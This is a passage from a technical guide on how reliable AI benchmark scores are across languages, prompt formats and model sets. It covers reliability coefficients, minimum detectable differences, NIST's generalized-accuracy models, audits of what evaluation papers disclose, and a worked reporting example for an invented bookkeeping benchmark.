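| Three-parameter model | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.691 | 0.729 |

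On MGSM, the method of choosing items made almost no difference. Even random items gave a correlation of 0.96 within a language, since 125 problems are plenty for ranking such a varied group of models. The high correlations between languages are therefore weak evidence that item parameters carry over. On Global MMLU, the one-parameter model did best, but choosing items by the share of models that solve them worked equally well between languages and requires no item response model.

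The 1.000 needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. It is a median over subject areas that have about 67 items each, so the typical half-test of 33 items reproduced the full ranking perfectly. If h is the correlation between two halves of a test, the correlation of one half with the whole test is

√((1 + h) / 2)

A random half of MGSM correlated at 0.96 with the whole test, which implies a correlation between halves (h) of about 0.84 and a reliability of about 0.91 for the full test. The conversion is approximate because these are rank correlations. For Global MMLU, the correlation between a random half and the whole was 0.70, almost exactly the √½ expected when the two halves are uncorrelated (h = 0).

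One half of such a test can match the whole perfectly, probably because the other half hardly varies between models. The one-parameter model tends to select items that about half of the models solve, and leaves out those that nearly all solve or nearly all fail. If the left-out items give every model practically the same score, removing them can't change the order. The published measures of fit support this explanation. The one-parameter model's average prediction error per answer was 0.18 on Global MMLU, compared with 0.43 on MGSM and 0.69 for a coin toss. An error of 0.18 is typical of an item that about 96% of models answer the same way.

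The 1.000 therefore probably reflects a test with many useless items rather than especially good item parameters. It is also odd, because a hundred small models of varied strength would normally disagree on many MMLU questions, and the two halves of such a test would normally correlate. A scoring problem could produce this pattern, so it would be worth checking the share of models that solved each item before drawing any conclusion from the Global MMLU columns.

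### Low scores in poorly served languages

Reliability can fall in a new language even if the translation is flawless. Suppose a benchmark has 250 questions with four options each. In English, the models average 70% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and KR-21 is 0.94. In a language the models barely know, they average 28% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and KR-21 falls to 0.34.

Measurement error shrinks along with the spread of scores near the top of the scale, but not near the bottom, where models still get some questions right by guessing. A model that guesses on all 250 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points, almost the same as the 2.9 points of a model that scores 70%.

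Low reliability in one language also lowers the agreement between languages. If two tests would rank the models identically without any measurement error, their observed correlation is still only about

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

which here is √(0.94 × 0.34), or 0.57. Someone who saw that correlation might blame the translation or conclude that the models' order really changes, when neither is true.

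In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) ranked models on exam questions that people wrote in 91 languages, so translation can't explain differences between the rankings. They compared the ranking in each language with the ranking by average score over all languages. The median correlation was 0.952, but the correlation for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, was 0.007.

The best model scored 27.0% on the 993 Oromo questions, which have four options each. If all 23 models had guessed every answer, the expected best score would be nearly 28%. The Oromo scores therefore show no sign of real differences between models, so there is no ranking to compare. A faulty answer key would have the same effect as ignorance of the language, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible. In Galician, the best model scored only 31.7%. Because Galician is closely related to Portuguese,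 the questions or the key are a more likely cause there.

Weak models cause the same problem in better-served languages. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) trained five small models to select tasks for *FIN-bench-v2*, a Finnish benchmark suite. They kept only tasks on which scores rose steadily during training, exceeded chance and noise, and ranked the models consistently. Finnish versions of MMLU and GSM8K (the English set on which MGSM is based) failed these criteria. This is a sensible reason not to use them for models of that size, but it isn't evidence that they would fail for stronger ones.

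### Ranking agreement on tests written in the language

Researchers publish ranking agreement more often than a reliability coefficient for each language. The median ranking correlation of 0.952 in INCLUDE-2.0 is encouraging, but the models' average scores ranged from 35% to 80%, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easy to reach. First place was less stable, with the overall winner, Gemini 3.5 Flash, coming first in 55 of the 91 languages. In 8 of the other 36, the top model's lead over it was statistically significant.

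INCLUDE-2.0 also has an English translation of every question. On region-specific questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.9% in the original languages and 69.2% in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.9% and 43.9%. Translating the questions shrank the gap between the models from 46 points to 25. Similar changes could easily reverse the ranking of two models that started a few points apart.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, asked whether translated MMLU ranks models in the same order as tests originally written in the target language. They compared 29 models on seven pairs of tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Agreement was highest for a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means that about 94% of model pairs were in the same order on both tests. For a set of facts about Sweden, tau was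 0.51, or about 75% of pairs.

The facts about Sweden were also the only questions without answer options, so the low figure may partly reflect the response format. With 29 models, the 95% interval ran from 0.25 to 0.74. Tau was 0.72 for the Estonian questions from an earlier version of INCLUDE. There were only 224 of these questions, so measurement error probably explains some of the disagreement.

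These models also varied widely in strength, from under 1 billion parameters to over 100 billion. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the native score after controlling for model size and reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did for four of the seven pairs. The evidence was fragile for two others, and there was none for the pair on facts about Sweden.

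Translated tests may also favor particular models. One of the five small models used to develop FIN-bench-v2 was trained on text machine-translated into Finnish, and it consistently beat the models trained on text by Finnish authors. Most of the tasks were also translations, so Kytöniemi and colleagues suspect that the shared style inflated that model's scores.

### Running the check

The check needs every model's answer to every item in each language, with the same prompt format and scorer throughout.

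1. Count the unreadable answers in each language, as for prompt formats, and look out for local number formats and numerals.
2. Calculate KR-20 separately for each language, and compare the scores with the guessing rate.
3. Screen the items for shifts in difficulty with anchor items. Repeat this with anchors chosen from a different half of the models, to see whether the same items come up.
4. Run the same screening on two English paraphrases of the benchmark. This gives the share of items that shift without any translation.
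5. Have bilingual reviewers read the flagged items, along with some that the screening passed. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews to Identify and Interpret Translation Differential Item* *Functioning*, combined statistics with review in this way for English and French school tests.
6. Correct or remove the faulty items, run the corrected ones again, and recalculate reliability.
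7. Compare the rankings between languages, allowing for the reliability in each.

Reviewers should remove an item only if they find something wrong with it. Removing every item that is unusually hard in Swahili would make the two versions agree better, but it could also remove the items that show which models have poor Swahili.

Finally, the analyst divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the scores in two languages correlate at 0.60. If the reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.65. The models' order then really differs between the languages, and the English figure doesn't describe how well the benchmark ranks models in the other language. If the reliabilities are 0.94 and 0.34, the corrected value is slightly above 1. The data are then consistent with identical rankings but too noisy to rule out very different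 ones.

Raising the reliability from 0.34 to 0.80 would take about eight times as many questions, or 2,000 instead of 250. Using easier questions would probably take less work, since the scores can better reflect differences between models when the models don't have to guess.

With only two models, the analyst can check whether the gap between them changes across languages. Suppose one model leads by 6 points in English and 1 point in Swahili on a 250-question benchmark, and in each language exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions. The standard error is about 2.8 points for each gap and about 4 points for the change between languages, so the 5-point change could easily be due to chance. With four times as many questions, the standard error would be half as large, and the same change would be good evidence that the lead depends on the language.

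## Deciding whether to reuse a figure, and reporting it

Someone with a published reliability figure and a new set of models can reuse the figure unchanged, correct it, or estimate a new one. The choice depends partly on what the scores are for, so the procedure starts with their intended use.

1. Name the decision: ranking several models, judging whether one model beats another, or comparing one model's score with a fixed threshold.
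2. Describe the new models and the format, scorer, language and settings of the new test.
3. Look up the same details for the original study, including what each row of its results stood for.
4. List the differences.
5. Reuse the figure if none of them could matter for the decision. Correct it if a formula covers every one that could. Otherwise, collect new data.

Each decision needs a different number.

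| Decision | Error that matters | Number to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rank several models | Relative error, compared with the spread of the models | Generalizability coefficient |
| Judge a gap between two models | Relative error | Minimum detectable difference, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance) |
| Compare one score with a threshold | Absolute error, which includes shifts shared by all models | Margin of 1.96 × √(error variance) |

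NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, also puts the evaluation's purpose first. It recommends scoring every model in the same way but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. The ranking then compares models together with their prompts, so a reliability figure from one standard prompt doesn't apply.

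### Which differences a formula can correct

| Difference from the original study | What the correction takes |
|---|---|
| Scores more or less spread out | The spread correction, if the error variance is the same |
| Scores at a different level, on right-or-wrong items | KR-21, from the new mean and standard deviation |
| More or fewer items, formats or judges of the same kind | A projection from published variance components |
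| Rows were configurations, but the decision is about models | The variance between configurations of one model, if published |
| A threshold decision, when the study only ranked models | The variance components for items, formats and judges |
| A new judge | New judgments of saved responses |
| A new prompt format or scaffold | New runs of several models |
| A new language | New runs, and a check of the translated items |
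| An unfamiliar family, or much stronger models | The new models' answers to individual items |

The first five rows need only arithmetic if the original study published the necessary numbers. The other four need new data, because a formula can only rescale error that somebody has measured.

Even the spread correction assumes that the new models' errors are as large as the old ones. Brain-imaging researchers often have to make this assumption, since one scan can cost over $10,000 and most studies of a scan's reliability use young, healthy men. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, proposed adding a factor τ for how much larger the standard error might be in the new group:

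new reliability = 1 − τ² × old error variance / new observed variance

In one of Matheson's examples, a brain measurement had a reliability of only 0.32 among similar volunteers. A later study covered a wide range of ages, and its standard deviation was 3.2 times as large. If the standard error stayed the same (τ = 1), the reliability would rise to 0.93. If the standard error doubled, the reliability would still be 0.73, so the measurement was good enough for the later study in either case.

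The benchmark from the earlier spread example has a corrected reliability of 0.44. If the new models' standard error is 20% larger than the old one, that figure falls to 0.20, and if it is 20% smaller, the figure rises to 0.64. An analyst who needs 0.80 can reject the benchmark without new data, but one who could accept 0.50 has to measure the new models' standard error. Matheson also recommends a new study when the error is likely to be much larger.

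The comparison is worth writing down. *A Meta-Analysis of the Reliability of Second Language Listening Tests (1991–2022)* cites a review of life satisfaction research in which many studies borrowed a reliability figure and none gave a valid justification.

### Planning a new estimate with a pilot

A new estimate can start with a small crossed pilot, in which every model answers the same items under every combination of conditions. Messing recommends including the conditions that will vary in use, then using the pilot's variance components to predict the error of larger designs. In one of Messing's tests, a small sample led to the same broad advice as a full run eight times as large.

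As an example, take an invented benchmark called Cashbook-500, which has 500 bookkeeping questions marked right or wrong against an answer key. In the pilot, 12 models answer 100 of the questions in five formats. Counting each answer as 0 or 100 points, the variance components are 36 squared points for models, 300 for the interaction between models and items, 9 for the interaction between models and formats, and 900 for everything else that affects rankings. With k items and n formats, the error variance is

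300/k + 9/n + 900/(k × n)

| Items | Formats | Answers per model | Error variance | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 21.0 | 0.63 | 12.7 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 11.4 | 0.76 | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 6.6 | 0.85 | 7.1 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 2.8 | 0.93 | 4.6 points |
| 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 4.3 points |

If each model gives 500 answers, asking 100 questions in five formats is clearly better than asking 500 questions in one format. At 2,500 answers per model, the choice hardly matters.

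Messing found a similar pattern when estimating a model's average score on MMLU. Once a test had used every available question, spending the remaining calls on other prompts eventually cut the error to about half that of a single-prompt test. Asking each question three times in the same format was the worst use of the budget, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the planned design. More data also eventually stops being worth the cost. On AILuminate, going from nine to 120 times the usual cost reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

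A pilot's projections are uncertain. With 12 models and five formats, the estimated model-by-format component is 9, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 20. The minimum detectable difference for 500 items and five formats could therefore be between 3.5 and 6.1 points, even if the other components are exactly right. The projections also apply only to formats like those in the pilot, and Messing advises treating them as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule.

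### How few models a figure may rest on

The variance between models is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because every model contributes only one case however many questions it answers. If the scores are roughly normal and the n models are independent, the 95% interval for the variance between them runs from

(n − 1) × s² / χ²(0.975) to (n − 1) × s² / χ²(0.025)

where s² is the estimate and the two χ² values are percentiles of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten models, those percentiles are 19.0 and 2.7, so the interval runs from about 0.47 to 3.3 times the estimate.

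| Independent models | Lower end, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.26 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.13 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.35 |

These intervals are for the observed variance. The true variance is proportionally more uncertain because it is what remains after subtracting the error. Related models also increase the uncertainty. By the earlier formula for model families, a panel of 40 might be equivalent to 13 independent models, and its interval would run from 0.51 to 2.7.

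### Why the minimum detectable difference is often better

The minimum detectable difference leaves out the variance between models. In the earlier format example, one format gave an error variance of 10 squared points, so the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √20, or about 8.8 points. Averaging over ten formats reduces the error variance to 1 and the minimum detectable difference to about 2.8 points.

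Suppose those figures came from ten models that each ran in all ten formats. The estimate of error would have 81 degrees of freedom (9 × 9), but the estimate of variance between models would have only 9. The reliability of the ten-format average is 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.94. The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 points, with an interval from about 2.4 to 3.3. A reader judging a five-point gap can use the minimum detectable difference but would learn little from the reliability.

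Authors can use the interval around the error variance to calculate one for the minimum detectable difference, as *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale and PROMIS® Ability to Participate* did for two questionnaires used in rehabilitation.

A gap below the minimum detectable difference may still be real. If the true gap exactly equals the minimum detectable difference, the observed gap will fall short of it half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (12.5 points with one format, 4.0 with ten) instead of 1.96. For this sort of reason, Matheson warns against treating the minimum detectable difference as a power analysis.

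The minimum detectable difference is also meant for comparing one pair of models chosen in advance. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and by chance alone about two of those would differ by more than this amount.

The minimum detectable difference also can't show which of two benchmarks separates models better, because it is measured in each benchmark's own points. In Anand's data, it was 1.24 points on the screened items and 0.63 on MT-Bench, but systems' scores were also much further apart on the screened items. Relative to the standard deviation between systems, it was 1.77 on the screened items and 2.67 on MT-Bench, so the screened items separated systems better.

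Anand compared these values with improvements claimed in published papers. Of the improvements that could be converted to a five-point range, 17 were on MT-Bench, and their median was 0.17 points. All 17 were below 0.54 points, the minimum detectable difference with one judge and all 80 MT-Bench questions.

The minimum detectable difference of 0.54 includes disagreement between judges, which is irrelevant if a paper claims only that its system scores better with the judge it used. Without that disagreement, Anand's figures give a minimum of about 0.25, which is still more than the median improvement. Both minimums may be too high for papers that used MT-Bench's own template, which was somewhat more precise than Anand's general rubric. The 17 papers may well have found real improvements, but most of the gaps they reported are too small to show this.

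Authors who report an interval often make it too narrow. Anand found that resampling only the items, as careful authors usually do, gave intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow for one judge. In Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but covered the correct value only 78% of the time with 2,000. The additional matches narrowed the interval, but it remained centered on the average for that one judge and prompt.

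### Accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and on similar ones

Whether the choice of questions counts as error depends on the claim being made. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

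The difference is easiest to see in the standard errors. Let B be the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly, and let W be the average variance between repeated answers to one question. With k questions and r runs, the error variances are

benchmark accuracy: W / (k × r)

generalized accuracy: B/k + W / (k × r)

A model that always solves the same 160 of 200 questions and always fails the other 40 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, since repeating the test would change nothing, but its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. If another model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its benchmark and generalized accuracy both have a standard error of 2.8 points after one run and 0.9 points after ten.

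NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes a milder version of this contrast. Models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their results differed more from question to question. The table task would therefore benefit more from extra questions, and the logic task from extra runs.

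Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the probability P of a correct answer follows

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + u

where θ is the AI model's ability and u is how easy the question is. The analyst treats the values of u as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates its variance from the answers. This is the one-parameter model of item response theory, with difficulty as a random quantity. From the fitted model, the analyst can calculate the average P over all questions of that kind.

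On 22 frontier models and three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite), the approach gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from a plain average, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, and the analyst can check some of these assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether one model counts as better can depend on which kind of accuracy the reader's claim is about.

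NIST AI 800-3 generalizes from one set of questions to similar questions. Keller and colleagues compared results across the languages of Global-MMLU Lite, but neither the abstract nor NIST's summary describes a way to carry a result over to an untested language, another prompt format or a new AI model. Statistical models of this kind can include terms for formats and judges, as Messing's does, but only if the data contain more than one of each.

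### What published evaluations disclose

Researchers can compare a new test with the original study only if that study described its conditions. Anand audited papers from 2024 to 2026, using a language model to extract what each one disclosed. Of 227 papers that used a judge to compare systems, 45.8% reported any uncertainty and 19.8% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation. Most papers named the judge (91.2%), but only 38.8% gave its version.

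The text gives 227 as the basis for these percentages, but the table caption gives 92, so the sample size is unclear. The result for repetition is better supported. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the language model's answers found that 16.7% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, compared with 20.0% in the model's answers for the same papers. Anand considers 19.8% an upper bound because it includes papers that repeated calls only to swap the order of the answers. The figure for uncertainty is less certain, and Anand's abstract gives a range of 46% to 67%.

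Leaderboards and developers' announcements disclose even less. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the sampling temperature was missing for 93.9%. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average.

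Missing settings matter because reported scores often differ. In 94 of 181 cases where several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the 5% threshold isn't adjusted for the number of questions. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether a difference comes from chance or from the format or scoring.

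The evaluation conditions of agent benchmarks are even harder to match. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluation. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully specified the software environment in which the agents ran. The sample is small, but the missing details matter because reliability is most sensitive to conditions in agent benchmarks, where rankings depend so much on the scaffold.

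If the original study doesn't report a condition that could change the ranking, the analyst should treat that condition as a difference between the study and the new use. Asking the authors for the setting takes less work than running a new pilot. Asking for the answers to individual items is better still, because the analyst can then recalculate the study's figures.

### A model reporting statement

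Medical researchers have a checklist for this kind of report, the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021). Authors who follow it specify the populations of subjects and raters, the number of each, the number of repeated observations, and how they chose the sample size. These items transfer easily to AI benchmarks, with models as subjects and judges as raters. NIST is also working on general guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a January 2026 draft with a section on analyzing and reporting results.

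The statement below for Cashbook-500 assumes that the developers followed the pilot with a full study of all 500 questions in five formats and found the same variance components.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Comparing models on bookkeeping questions |
| Benchmark | Cashbook-500, version 1.1, all 500 questions |
| Models | 12, each from a different base model, released January to September 2026 |
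| Scores | 59% to 81%, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 6.2 points |
| What one row stands for | One model at its default settings, without tools |
| Conditions | English; five formats chosen at random from 48; answer key; limit of 8,000 tokens |
| Runs | One answer per question in each format, with no stored responses |
| Readable answers | At least 98% for every model in every format |
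| Counted as error | Choice of questions, choice of formats, run-to-run noise |
| Not covered | Other languages, scaffolds and tools |
| Minimum detectable difference | 4.6 points over five formats (95% interval 4.0 to 5.6); 9.4 points in one format |
| Reliability | 0.93 over five formats (95% interval about 0.86 to 0.98); 0.76 in one format |
| Margin on a single score | ±4.5 points over five formats |
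| Variance components | Models 36; model-by-question 300; model-by-format 9; remainder 900; questions 800; formats 4; question-by-format 50 |

The last three components matter only for the margin on a single score.

Suppose a company runs two new models in one of the 48 formats, and they score 74% and 68%. The 6-point gap is below the 9.4 points needed with one format, so the company can't tell which model is better. If it runs four more formats and the average gap is still 6 points, that exceeds the 4.6 needed with five formats, and the first model is probably better. Both models score within the range of the original 12, which makes it more plausible that their errors are similar in size to those of the original models.

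### Signs that a reused figure has failed

Some failures show up only after the new scores come in. The limits below are for Cashbook-500, but anyone can calculate the equivalents for another benchmark if its variance components are published.

- **An original model's score doesn't reproduce.** If one of the 12 models is still available, the company can run it again in one of the original formats. Its score should be within 3.7 points of the published score for that format. A larger difference suggests that the settings, the scoring or the model itself has changed.
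- **The gap between two models moves too much.** The published components imply that the gap should rarely change by more than about 13 points between two formats. A larger change suggests that the new models react to formats more differently than the original ones did.
- **The new scores are outside the original range.** At 95%, for example, the error would probably be much smaller than the published figure, and so would the differences between models.
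- **Many answers are unreadable.** If the share for one model is well below 98%, the score may reflect the scoring software more than the model's bookkeeping.
- **One group of questions is far off.** A new model may do much better or worse on payroll questions than the original item statistics predict, even if its total looks normal.
- **A model differs from itself.** The company can collect two independent sets of answers from the same model and enter them as if they came from two models. If such pairs differ by more than the minimum detectable difference in over 5% of trials, the published error is too small. In a similar test of the protocol that most papers use, Anand found false differences in 2.5% of pairs. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two copies of one model react to formats and judges in the same way, so their scores can agree even when the interaction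 between models and formats is much larger than the published figure.
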